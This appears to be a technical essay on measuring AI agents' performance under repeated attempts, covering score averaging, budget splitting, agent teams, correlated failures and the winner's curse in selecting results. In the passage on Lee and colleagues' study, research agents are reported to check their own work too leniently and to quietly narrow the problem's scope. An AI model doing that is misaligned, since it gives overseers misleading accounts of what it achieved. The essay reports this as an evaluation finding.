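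Whether an averaged curve keeps rising steadily or flattens early can depend on how each task's scores are scaled. On Wang and colleagues' node-classification task, going from ten attempts to 100 adds 73 percent as much to the best score as going from one to ten, but on their GPU-kernel task it adds only 16 percent as much. Averaging the two tasks' raw scores gives 62 percent, because the node-classification scores are larger numbers and so count for more. Dividing each task's scores by its single-attempt mean before averaging gives 37 percent.

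If the scores have no cap, the task with the heaviest upper tail eventually accounts for most of the average's growth. When nine of ten tasks have stopped improving, all further growth in the average comes from the tenth.

The averaged result also depends on how jobs are graded and weighted. In *UpBench*, a second attempt with human feedback raised the share of jobs that met all essential criteria by 11.5 to 14 percentage points, but the average share of criteria met rose by only 6 to 9 points. The benchmark has 91 engineering jobs and 12 translation jobs, so a plain average gives engineering more than seven times the weight of translation. One of its measures instead weights jobs by what the clients paid, which would change how much each category counts.

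### What a straight line supports

RE-Bench is a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. Joel Becker, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, recalls that METR's researchers expected its best-of-k curve to flatten soon, because the tasks seemed far beyond models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An early graph even hinted at a slight leveling off between 12 and 20 attempts. With more data, the line never bent. (Becker adds that a single attempt does typically level off as it runs longer.)

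Averaging may explain part of this. If tasks level off at different values of k, the average can keep rising after several have stopped improving. The early hint of flattening may also have been noise, which is worst at the end of a curve. Plotting each task separately would help distinguish these explanations.

Forecasters in other fields have also predicted too early that trends would flatten. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how the United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates in several countries would level off, but the rates kept falling. A curve with a ceiling must flatten at some point, but knowing that there is a ceiling isn't enough to predict when.

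Other average curves do flatten within a modest number of attempts. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports average success rates of 29, 35, 39, 43, 45 and 46 percent as the number of attempts doubled from one to 32. The gain per doubling fell from about six percentage points to about one, and Epoch AI guessed that the curve would level off below 50 percent. As a check, it ran ten unsolved problems another 100 times each and got no successes. Those thousand failures suggest that the average success probability on the ten problems was below about 0.3 percent.

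That ceiling applied to the models and answer key of the time. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Epoch AI later corrected 135 problems and removed twelve, after which all scores rose. Newer models reached about 87 percent on the main tiers. Errors in the old key may have caused some of the flattening.

When a curve is straight on a logarithmic axis, each doubling of k has added about the same amount so far. Toby Ord's essay for Forethought warns that such charts make progress look better than it is, because each equal gain requires multiplying the cost, a pattern he calls the signature of brute force. In the three-task example, each percentage point takes about 2.8 extra attempts per task between 10 and 100 attempts, and about 30 between 100 and 1,000. A new agent whose curve lies further to the left reaches the same scores at a lower cost, but Ord considers a steeper slope or a higher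 plateau a much better sign of progress.

A straight average curve also doesn't show that any single task will keep improving. Before extending the line, an evaluator can split the average's most recent gain by task. The three-task average gains 30 points between 100 and 1,000 attempts, 12 from task B and 18 from task C. Task B is then at its maximum, and task C can add only 12 more points to the average, but extending the line would add another 30 and predict an impossible average of 118 percent. Where scores have no cap, this check gives no upper limit, so the evaluator has to forecast each task from the upper tail of its own scores and average the forecasts.

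## Longer attempts, independent attempts and teams

A forecast holds only for the kind of attempt used to make it. On the GPU-kernel task, the best of Wang and colleagues' 100 separate agents reached 11.8 calls per millisecond. Many scores were just below 12, so a fit to the upper tail would probably have shown a ceiling there. But teams of ten agents that shared their findings averaged 13.1, so that ceiling would have applied only to agents working alone for twelve hours.

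An evaluator with a fixed budget has to decide how long each attempt runs and whether agents can see each other's work. Each combination of these choices has its own score distribution and best-of-k curve.

### One long attempt or several short ones

A budget of B tokens allows either one run of length B or k independent runs of length B/k. If p(t) is the chance that a run of length t succeeds on a pass-or-fail task, splitting the budget gives a higher chance of at least one success when 1 − (1 − p(B/k))^k is larger than p(B). For example, if the long run succeeds 60 percent of the time, ten short runs do better as long as each succeeds more than 8.8 percent of the time. Splitting works poorly when a task needs more work than a short run can finish, because p(B/k) is then close to zero.

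McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured this trade-off at AISI. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, ten times on each task of five benchmarks. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer it submitted was correct. They used the same records to compare one run with the whole budget against 2, 5 or 10 runs that split it equally. The table gives average success rates at each benchmark's largest budget.

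| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One run | Ten runs | Gain (points) | Ten runs overtake one at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 23–30 million |
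| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 9–10 million |

Splitting the budget across ten runs helped even at small budgets on the two benchmarks where the model only has to write an answer. On the other three, where the agent works with tools in an environment that keeps its state, ten runs did better only near the largest budget. The 2.8-point gain on FrontierMath is tiny, equal to about a third of one problem on the 12-problem test.

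Part of the gain from using ten runs probably comes from restarting agents that had stopped producing new answers. A run ended early if it submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On every benchmark except TerminalBench, 92 to 100 percent of runs without feedback ended this way. A single run therefore often left some of its budget unused.

Newer models tended to gain less from splitting on all five benchmarks. The pattern was clearest on TerminalBench, where the rank correlation between release date and gain was −0.73. Six models form 15 pairs, and the newer model gained less in 13 of them. On SWE-Bench Pro, the correlation was only −0.33, and the newer model gained less in 10 of the 15 pairs. Three of the newer models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models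 often make better use of a long run. Newer models also fail less often on a single run, which leaves less room for improvement.

Most of these tasks are not research, and all of the comparisons score attempts as pass or fail. HealthBench has graded scores, but McFadyen and colleagues counted a score above the overall median of 0.38 as a pass. With the threshold at the median, pass@10 has plenty of room to rise, and the best graded score may have risen much less.

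Research tasks with a running score can behave differently, because a short attempt has usually produced a scored result by the time it stops. Wang and colleagues' agents on node classification averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. The second six hours added 0.7 points, but they would have had to add about 3.4 to raise the best score more than extra six-hour attempts would. With 120 agent-hours in total, the best of 20 six-hour attempts scored 71.4, compared with about 69 for the best of ten twelve-hour attempts.

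That comparison covers one task, and the six-hour scores come from agents that were planning for twelve hours. On another task in the same study, involving a kernel that generates text one token at a time, no agent had a valid version until several hours in, so a curve for two-hour attempts would have been flat at zero. Before choosing a length, an evaluator can plot the average score of a few long runs against time. If the average has almost stopped rising, a larger number of shorter attempts is probably a better use of the budget.

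### Separate agents, small teams and one large team

Wang and colleagues' main experiment kept the time per agent fixed and varied which agents could see whose work. Their 12 tasks come from six benchmarks and range from formal proofs to structural design. Every agent used Qwen3.8-27B and had 12 hours, or six on the browser-exploit task.

Team members worked in separate environments but could post and read notes on a shared forum. The forum software attached the posting agent's current best score to each post. Nobody assigned roles or work, and a team's score was the score of the best submission by any member. For each task, the pools held about 100 separate agents and about ten teams of ten.

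| Task | One agent | Best of 10 agents | One team of ten | Best of 100 agents | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity inversion | 9.5 | 21.0 | 22.3 | 33.1 | 34.6 |
| Groundwater source | 49.1 | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Node classification | 52.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Ad placement | 62.0 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Formal proofs | 3.5 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
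| Load balancing | 0.566 | 0.720 | 0.643 | 0.750 | 0.820 |
| Active learning | 0.451 | 0.520 | 0.530 | 0.560 | 0.550 |
| Browser exploit | 3.75 | 4.98 | 5.40 | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| GPU kernel | 7.27 | 11.21 | 13.12 | 11.83 | 16.54 |
| Decoding kernel | 0.72 | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |
| Vision-network speedup | 3.58 | 5.65 | 6.74 | 6.29 | 8.33 |
| Cantilever design | 7.81 | 11.06 | 11.60 | 11.50 | 11.70 |

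The gain from running separate agents leveled off early. Fifty agents produced 81 to 100 percent of the gain that 100 agents produced, depending on the task. If scores were normally distributed, fifty would produce 90 percent.

With 100 agents, ten teams of ten beat separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, by an average of 27 percent. More than half of that average comes from the formal proofs task, where teams closed almost three times as many gaps as separate agents. The median gain was 13 percent. With ten agents, a single team was ahead on eight tasks, and its average lead was 10 percent, or about 3 percent without the formal proofs.

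One team lost to ten separate agents on four tasks, for different reasons. Team scores varied a lot on the groundwater and load-balancing tasks, so a single team could easily have a bad run. On ad placement, ten separate agents already came close to the best known score, which left a team little room to do better. On the decoding kernel, most attempts failed completely, so the agents in a team had little worth sharing.

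Teams of 100 agents scored lower on average than teams of 64 on the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried both sizes. Ten teams of ten also beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent on these tasks, and on two of the tasks the team of 100 scored lower than the best of 100 separate agents. The likely cause is that teammates copy each other. In one small team, six of eight teammates resubmitted a peer's new best solution within ten minutes. If members of a large team do the same, they will soon all be working on the same idea.

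This evidence is weaker than the rest because each of the largest team sizes was run only once or twice, and those teams' forum index listed only the newest 100 posts and any unread ones. Two teams of 50 reached the maximum score of 100 on node classification, so ten is not the best team size for every task.

On three tasks, Wang and colleagues also replaced the forum with a manager that assigned work and collected reports. These teams did worse than both forum teams and separate agents at every budget. Workers had to wait for the manager and learned of each other's findings only through it.

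The results changed again when eight of the tasks were run with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams still won at every budget on the groundwater and GPU-kernel tasks. Their lead in speeding up the vision network shrank from 11 percent with ten agents to 2 percent with 100. Teams and separate agents tied on three tasks. On formal proofs, where teams had gained most with the weaker model, separate agents were now about a point ahead at every budget. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a team's advantage with one model will hold with another.

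### Mean, spread and number of samples

To explain these results, Wang and colleagues use a simple formula. Suppose the scores of one kind of attempt are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each attempt costs c agents. A budget of B agents then buys B/c attempts, and the expected best score is about

μ + σ√(2 ln(B/c)),

by the growth law for normal scores. For separate agents c is 1, and for teams of ten it is 10. A higher mean adds the same amount at any budget. A higher cost reduces the number of attempts, but that number matters only through the square root of a logarithm. One team of 100 is a single attempt, so it gains nothing from selection and its expected score is just its mean.

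Because the square-root formula overestimates the gain, the forecasts below use the exact values, 1.54 standard deviations for ten attempts and 2.51 for 100. On node classification, individual agents have a mean score of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, while teams have a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5. The forecast for 100 agents is 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7, and the measured score was 81.5. The forecast for ten teams is 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1, and the measured score was 95.1.

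Let σ be the standard deviation of single agents' scores. If team scores vary equally, teams of ten break even when their mean score is higher than the agents' by 1.30σ at 20 agents, 0.97σ at 100 and 0.73σ at 1,000. Teams need a larger lead if their scores vary less. They did on node classification, which raises the required lead at 100 agents to 1.4σ, but the teams' actual lead was 2.3σ.

The formula also explains why teams improved faster as the budget grew. From 10 to 20 agents, each extra agent added 1.27 percent to the best score for teams and 0.64 percent for separate agents. This increase takes teams from one attempt to two, where any best-of-k curve is steep. The teams' curve will also flatten once there are many teams.

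On nine of the 12 tasks, the formula correctly predicts whether teams or separate agents do better at 100 agents. Always guessing that teams win would be right on ten. The formula identifies both tasks where separate agents won, but wrongly predicts that they would win on three others.

| Task | 100 agents, forecast | Measured | Ten teams, forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node classification | 81.7 | 81.5 | 92.1 | 95.1 |
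| Ad placement | 106.9 | 77.3 | 77.1 | 77.8 |
| Cantilever design | 14.3 | 11.5 | 11.8 | 11.7 |
| GPU kernel | 15.5 | 11.8 | 15.6 | 16.5 |
| Formal proofs | 14.8 | 19.0 | 47.4 | 54.8 |
| Decoding kernel | 2.51 | 2.36 | 2.33 | 2.16 |

The forecast of 106.9 for ad placement is impossible, since scores on that task stop at 100. Failed runs cause this error because the formula assumes a normal curve, which is symmetric, so very low scores lead it to predict equally extreme high ones. For example, if 90 percent of runs score 75 and the rest score zero, the mean is 67.5 and the standard deviation is 22.5. The formula then gives 123.9 for the best of 100 runs, although no run can score more than 75.

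On the GPU kernel, the results of separate agents level off near 12, and the formula greatly overestimates them. It therefore predicts that teams will lead by only 0.8 percent, when the measured lead was 40 percent. This still counts as one of the nine correct predictions because teams did lead.

The opposite error occurs on formal proofs, where both forecasts are too low. Most agents prove very little and a few do much better, and a normal curve underestimates how well those few do. On the decoding kernel, both forecasts are 6 to 8 percent too high, so the errors cancel when the two are compared.

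Wang and colleagues agree that accurate forecasts require fitting the upper part of the distribution. They suggest that a few runs of any method are enough to estimate its mean and standard deviation, and that the formula can then be used to judge whether the method is worth its cost. This is a reasonable first screen if few runs fail and scores are not near a ceiling. But even if scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from ten runs has a standard error of about 24 percent.

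### When sharing beats many more separate attempts

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) asked in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* how many separate agents it takes to match one team. They used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent must work out the rules of an unfamiliar grid world and clear six to ten levels. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely finishes a game. Newer models solve the games easily, which would leave nothing to compare. They ran each game 64 times with a single agent and 20 times with each team size.

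Teams of three agents finished 4.6 percent of their games, while the best of three separate agents finished 1.4 percent. With five agents, the figures were 8.0 percent for teams and 2.2 percent for the best separate agent. Matching a team of three took 13 separate agents, 4.3 times as many, and matching a team of five took 33, or 6.6 times as many.

These multipliers rest on very few successes. Teams of five finished only four of the 25 games. On two of the four, the success rate for the best of five separate agents was 7.8 percent, which is what one success among 64 agents would give. If two of the 64 had succeeded on each of these games, about 21 separate agents would have matched the team of five, and if none had succeeded, no number of agents would have matched it. The multiplier of 6.6 could therefore easily have been about 4, or undefined.

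The evidence that sharing helped is much stronger than the evidence for any particular multiplier. On the game LP85, none of the 64 single agents succeeded, while 65 percent of the teams of five did. Making an attempt longer did not work as well as sharing. A single agent with five times the usual number of actions never finished the game SB26 and did far worse than the team on LP85.

Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a model of a task that has m steps in a fixed order. An agent working alone has to find every step itself, so the time k separate agents take to finish the task is the smallest of their total times. In a team, everyone moves on as soon as anyone finds the next step, so the total time is the sum of the fastest times for each step.

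Suppose a task has ten steps, each taking an agent an exponentially distributed time with a mean of one hour. A team of five that shares its progress then needs 10/5 = 2 hours on average, while the fastest of five separate agents needs about 6.6 hours. If the task has only one step, both need 12 minutes on average.

One team on a packing task worked as such a relay. The first agent proposed placing pieces where they touch the most occupied cells, but its program was too slow. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the first agent's message and made it fast enough to try every orientation. A third improved the rule by also counting contact with the walls of the box. The team reached 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 separate agents. There were twenty teams of three, so both scores are the best from 60 agents, but each is a single observation of a maximum. In longer runs with teams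 of four, the best scores were 0.922 and 0.910, so 0.945 was probably lucky even for a team.

Independent agents did better than teams under two conditions, one of which was a small budget. On ARC-AGI-3, separate agents led until each had used about 400,000 output tokens, because team members first spend effort on reading and coordinating. When five agents had to share the number of actions one agent usually gets, the team did worse than a single agent on both games tested.

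The other condition was a lack of reliable feedback during the work. On the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the grader runs only at the end, so agents can't tell which of a teammate's results to build on. A single agent solved 52.5 percent of the tasks, teams of two solved 60.7 percent, and at least one of two separate agents solved 62.4 percent. The separate agents also had the advantage of two chances at each task, while a team submitted one shared answer. The gap between the teams and the separate agents is about one and a half tasks and comes from only two team trials, so it shows at most that sharing didn't help.

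Two of Wang and colleagues' tasks provide a rough check of Park and colleagues' explanation, because agents on those tasks got no official score until the end and had to test their own work. Ten teams beat 100 separate agents by 9 percent on load balancing and lost to them by 2 percent on active learning. Both results are below the median gain, as the explanation would suggest, but two tasks can't confirm it.

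### Shared blind spots

The team model assumes that agents keep searching in different directions after they share a result. Park and colleagues describe the case where they don't. If k agents behave like g groups, with everyone in a group doing the same thing, the team finds new steps only as fast as g agents would. In the ten-step example, five agents in two groups would need 5 hours. If all five did the same thing, they would need 10 hours, which is longer than the 6.6 hours for agents working separately.

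Agents can duplicate work even without copying each other. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents shared notes while working on a task based on libexpat, a program that reads XML files. Within 13 minutes, two of them had each built the same two features, and the second versions did not improve the best score. The first overlap arose before either agent could see the other's attempt, so the two agents, at the same point in the task, had independently chosen the same next step.

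The same tendency affects separate runs of one model. Runs that look alike can still be independent, so the forecast needs no correction if the pool comes from the task itself. The forecast goes wrong when an evaluator takes the success rate or spread from other tasks.

Suppose a model never finds the key idea on 80 percent of tasks and finds it in 5 percent of attempts on the rest, so its average success rate is 1 percent. An evaluator who treats 1,000 attempts on a new task as independent draws at that rate will forecast a more than 99.9 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^1000). The true chance is 20 percent. In Park and colleagues' terms, the 1,000 attempts are worth about 22 independent ones, and more attempts would barely raise that number.

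Attempts on this new task are correlated from the evaluator's point of view, because each failure makes it more likely that the task is one with a blind spot, and therefore that the next attempt will fail too. Putting a benchmark's average success rate into the pass@k formula produces the same overestimate.

Graded scores have the same problem. Suppose an evaluator pools normally distributed scores from many tasks on a common scale and finds a standard deviation of 10 points. The evaluator would forecast a gain of 25.1 points for the best of 100 attempts at a new task. But if half of the variance comes from differences between tasks, scores on any one task have a standard deviation of only 7.1 points, and the expected gain over that task's mean is 17.7 points. In general, if a share ρ of the variance is common to all attempts at a task, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ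 at 0.9, it would be 7.9 points.

Sorting attempts by approach reveals the same structure within a task. If most of the spread in results comes from a few approaches and each agent picks one at random, the attempts are still independent, and a pool of attempts at the task includes the variation from that choice. But if every attempt starts from the same document or suggested plan, a mistake in it can affect all of them. To forecast results for other starting points, an evaluator needs pools from several starting points.

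Correlation also weakens the evidence from failures. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems from scientists, most of them at US national laboratories, and asked each agent for a follow-up paper on every problem. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions. If the papers were independent, this would put the average success rate below about 2.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. But Lee and colleagues found recurring weaknesses, such as checking their own work too leniently and quietly reducing the scope of the problem. If all nine agents had the same weakness on each problem, there would be only 15 independent results, and the upper limit would rise to 18 percent.

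The study had one paper from each agent on each problem, so it can't show how strongly repeated attempts by one agent are correlated. Measuring that would require running each agent several times on each problem and comparing the variation within problems with the variation between them.

Using several models may help, because one may find what another always misses, but it leaves fewer attempts for the better model. For k₁ independent attempts with one model and k₂ with another, the chance that the best score is at most x is F₁(x)^k₁ × F₂(x)^k₂, where F₁ and F₂ are the models' cumulative score distributions for that task. An evaluator can estimate each distribution separately from that model's attempts.

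### Do more agents only add speed?

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that more agents mostly help to solve problems faster, and that their value for solving harder problems falls off very quickly and may reach a limit. Naam therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs, unless researchers find much better ways to divide hard problems among agents. Naam is arguing against forecasts of an intelligence explosion, which assume far larger gains from parallel work than experiments have shown.

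Naam compares curves by setting the gain from one agent to ten equal to one unit. On Wang and colleagues' tasks, going from ten separate agents to 100 adds between 0.14 and 1.05 units, with a median of 0.44. If scores were normally distributed, it would add 0.63. So the second tenfold increase in separate agents usually adds less than the first.

Teams increase this gain only somewhat. If the evaluator uses separate agents or teams of ten, whichever scored higher at each budget, the median gain from the second tenfold increase rises to 0.59 units. The gain exceeds one unit only on formal proofs, where it is 1.6. Teams of 100 did worse than teams of 64, which also supports Naam, though this comparison rests on very few runs.

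The claim that extra agents add speed but little ability fits these data less well. On the GPU kernel, eight of ten teams beat the best of 100 separate agents. On LP85, five agents that shared their findings usually finished a game that none of 64 separate agents had finished. In both cases, sharing produced results that many more separate attempts did not. Naam may still be right about diminishing returns, because neither result shows what a thousand or a million communicating agents would add.

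The choice of scale matters here too, because a curve that flattens in calls per millisecond is only indirect evidence of how hard a problem the agents could solve.

Naam's chart extends the curves to a billion agents, though he acknowledges that there is less experimental data than one would like. Wang and colleagues' results cover two tenfold increases, from one agent to 100, and reaching a billion would take seven more. Any forecast that far beyond the data, whether skeptical or optimistic, depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

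OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and they solved something far harder than any of these tasks. Running the same model with 100 agents would show how much the size of the group contributed, and running it with 10,000 agents that could not communicate would show how much sharing contributed.

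## When the selected attempt is not the best one

The best-of-k score assumes that the selector always picks the best attempt, but real selectors make mistakes. Random errors in the selector's scores make the selected attempt look better than it is. Systematic errors can do more harm, because each extra attempt is another chance to pick a flawed result.

### The winner's curse

Suppose the true quality of attempts is normally distributed with standard deviation s. Each attempt's measured score is its quality plus an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation e. The selector keeps the attempt with the highest measured score.

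1. Measured scores are normal with variance s² + e². The highest of k lies on average c√(s² + e²) above the mean, where c is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws (2.51 for k = 100).
2. Differences in quality make up a share h = s²/(s² + e²) of that variance. An attempt that measures d above the mean has a true quality that is on average only h·d above it.
3. The winner's true quality therefore lies on average h·c√(s² + e²) above the mean, which equals c·s²/√(s² + e²).

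The highest score tends to overestimate the true quality of the attempt that earned it, an effect called the winner's curse. If measurement error varies as much as true quality (e = s), the highest score among 100 attempts is on average 2.51 × √2, or about 3.5, standard deviations of quality above the mean. The true quality of that attempt is on average half of that, about 1.8.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates three quantities that are easy to confuse. The winner's measured score exceeds its own true quality, here by 1.77, and exceeds the true quality of the best attempt by 1.04. The difference, 0.73, is the regret, which is the quality lost by picking the wrong attempt.

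| Error relative to spread in quality (e/s) | Winner's measured lead, k = 100 | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 |

The selected attempt's true lead over the mean equals the lead under perfect selection multiplied by r, the correlation between measured score and true quality. With normal errors, more attempts still help on average, but by less. If the errors have a heavy tail and quality does not, the highest scores consist mostly of error, and the winner's expected quality falls back toward the mean as the number of attempts, k, grows.

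An error that shifts every score equally, such as one caused by an unusually easy test set, does not affect which attempt is selected, but it can still make the reported score wrong.

The curse also applies within each attempt, because an agent tries many versions and submits the one with the best visible score. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight-delay study, each run could include 40 counted experiments, so ten runs could compare 400 versions on the same evaluation file. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that the resulting gap between validation and true performance can in principle be large, and examines why it stays small in ordinary machine-learning research.

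When the test set is small, the selected attempt's score can be well above its true accuracy. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better. When the models reused the same 16 questions for every decision, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a program that improves instructions automatically. When GEPA started from its own best result and used 16 validation questions, the reported gains were 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

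Even a single attempt can mislead if someone keeps it only when it beats a baseline. Suppose a change is worse than the baseline by e, where e is one standard deviation of the error in the measured difference. The change will still appear better 16 percent of the time, and in those cases the measured difference will be too favorable by about 1.5e on average.

### Correcting the winner's score

The simplest remedy is to score the winner again on data that wasn't used to choose it. Hu and Tang tested the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions, which increased the number of evaluations by about a tenth. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error was still as large as a typical gain, so measuring small improvements takes a few hundred unused questions.

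Scoring the winner again corrects its reported score but doesn't change which attempt is selected. To improve the selection, an evaluator can rescore the top ten attempts and pick the one with the highest average of its two scores. In the example with equal variances, this raises the winner's true lead from 1.8 to about 2.0. The new winner's average is again too high, so the final reported score should come from a third set of data.

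Keeping the sets apart from the start is safer. *AIRA_2* (2026), a system of research agents, divides the labeled data into three hidden parts: one to guide the search, one to select the final program, and one to measure its performance. Agents see only a score from the search set and never report their own results. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) added a similar split after a first study in which better scores could reflect either a better algorithm or memorized evaluation data.

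Scores on a separate validation set can be a good way to select an attempt. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that wrote 15 candidate programs at each step of a search and continued from one of them. Picking at random gave a final score of 0.684, averaged over 20 machine-learning tasks. Running all 15 and picking by validation score gave 0.748, and picking by test score gave 0.759. Picking by validation score thus achieved about 85 percent of the improvement over random choice that picking by test score did. A language model that only read the candidates reached 0.711, or 36 percent of that improvement, and one that could also run small pilot experiments reached 0.729.

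Without fresh data, an evaluator can shrink the winner's score toward the mean. The evaluator first estimates e² by scoring some attempts twice and taking half the average squared difference between the two scores. Suppose the mean is 60, the measured scores have a variance of 100, and e² is 36. Then h is 0.64, and a winner that scored 85 has an estimated quality of 60 + 0.64 × 25 = 76.

In Hu and Tang's tests with 16 questions, shrinking brought the winners' average advantage in a single round to within 0.6 points of its held-out value, compared with 5.0 points off without shrinking. Over whole runs, which reused the same questions, average errors in individual settings still reached 8.5 points with shrinking. Shrinking also assumes that all attempts come from one roughly normal distribution, so the corrected score will be too low if the winner used a rare approach that really is much better.

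The best correction depends on the purpose and on how much the options differ. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments that compare a few options. They recommend the uncorrected estimate when the options differ a lot and cross-fitting when they are similar. In cross-fitting, the evaluator chooses an option using one part of the data, scores it on another, then swaps the parts and averages the scores. An evaluator who only wants to pick well, and doesn't need an accurate estimate, should use all the data to choose.

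Fresh data cannot correct a scorer's systematic errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case without random noise in which a predictive model is accurate on past data but badly wrong about the option it ranks highest. For that option, the model predicts an outcome close to the best achievable, but the real outcome is zero, even with correct sample splitting.

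### A curve for the selector actually in use

If each run in the pool has both a selection score and a trustworthy final score, the evaluator can estimate the final score a real selector would achieve. The subset estimator stays the same, except that it sorts the runs by selection score and applies the weights to their final scores.

The earlier pool had final scores of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. If the selector ranks these runs, from worst to best, as 4, 2, 5, 9, 7, the weights for two attempts (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4) give an estimate of 6.7 instead of 7.1. For five attempts, the selector always picks the run that scored 7, so the estimate is 7 instead of 9.

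Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did a similar calculation for the flight-delay runs, drawing with replacement. They rejected runs that broke the task's data rules, chose the remaining run with the best score on the evaluation file, and scored it on a million hidden flights. The median result was 0.7412 for one attempt. Three attempts raised it by 0.0081 (95 percent interval 0.0063 to 0.0098), and ten raised it by 0.0136 (0.0113 to 0.0154).

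Running more attempts helped mostly by protecting against a bad run. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile of the delivered result by 0.0240 but the 95th by only 0.0076.

Selection was nearly perfect here because the scoring error was about a twentieth of the spread between runs. But the evaluation file and the hidden flights came from the same year. On flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their gain over the starting code, and the benefit of three attempts over one fell from 0.0081 to 0.0022.

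The formula for the winner's true lead predicts roughly this drop. Among attempts by the same agent and model, the rank correlation between the two years' scores was only 0.38, and the later year's scores had a typical standard deviation of 0.0060. The expected maximum of three standard normal draws is 0.85, so the predicted gain is about 0.4 × 0.0060 × 0.85, or 0.0020. A selector that is almost perfect for the test can therefore be weak at choosing attempts for later use.

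### How more attempts can make the result worse

So far, extra attempts have helped, though less than they seemed to. Yano and colleagues explain how they can do harm. When a grading model scores a mix of sound and flawed attempts, the selected result is sound only if the highest-scoring sound attempt beats the highest-scoring flawed one. This depends mostly on the two groups' average scores when there are few attempts, and on the upper tails of their score distributions when there are many.

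For normally distributed scores, this gives four patterns. The shares in the last column come from Yano and colleagues' comparison of the groups' means and spreads on real data.

| Sound attempts' mean score | Sound attempts' spread | Effect of more attempts | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Larger | Steady improvement | 18% |
| Lower | Larger | Worse at first, then better | 1% |
| Higher | Smaller | Better at first, then worse | 71% |
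| Lower | Smaller | Steady decline | 10% |

In the third pattern, the turnover point is roughly where the two groups' expected maxima are equal. Let Δμ be the sound attempts' advantage in mean score and Δσ their disadvantage in standard deviation. The square-root growth law for normal maxima gives the condition Δμ = Δσ√(2 ln k), so

k = exp(Δμ²/(2Δσ²)).

With a mean advantage of 1 and a spread disadvantage of 0.4, this is exp(1/0.32), or about 23 attempts.

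Yano and colleagues describe this as a rough scale, not the exact best number. The table shows the exact probability of selecting a sound result in one such case, where half the attempts are sound and the standard deviation is 1 for sound attempts and 1.4 for flawed ones.

| Attempts (k) | 1 | 2 | 7 | 23 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected result is sound | 50% | 61% | 67% | 65% | 56% | 38% | 18% |

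The probability peaks at seven or eight attempts and is only slightly lower at 23. The formula is very sensitive to its inputs. If the spread disadvantage were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the formula would give about 260 attempts.

For their real data, Yano and colleagues reused Brown and colleagues' answers for 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, and had six leading grading models score the answers. Correct answers had a higher average score than incorrect ones in 89 percent of cases, but the scores of incorrect answers usually varied more.

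Extra attempts reduced accuracy in some cases but not overall. With one of the grading models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, overall accuracy rose from 33 percent at 32 attempts to 39 percent at 8,192. In the cases where extra attempts hurt, it fell from 16 to 5 percent. This group includes only cases that declined, so its drop is little evidence of how common the problem is. Since 71 percent of cases meet the conditions for an eventual decline but overall accuracy was still rising, many cases probably start to decline only after 8,192 attempts.

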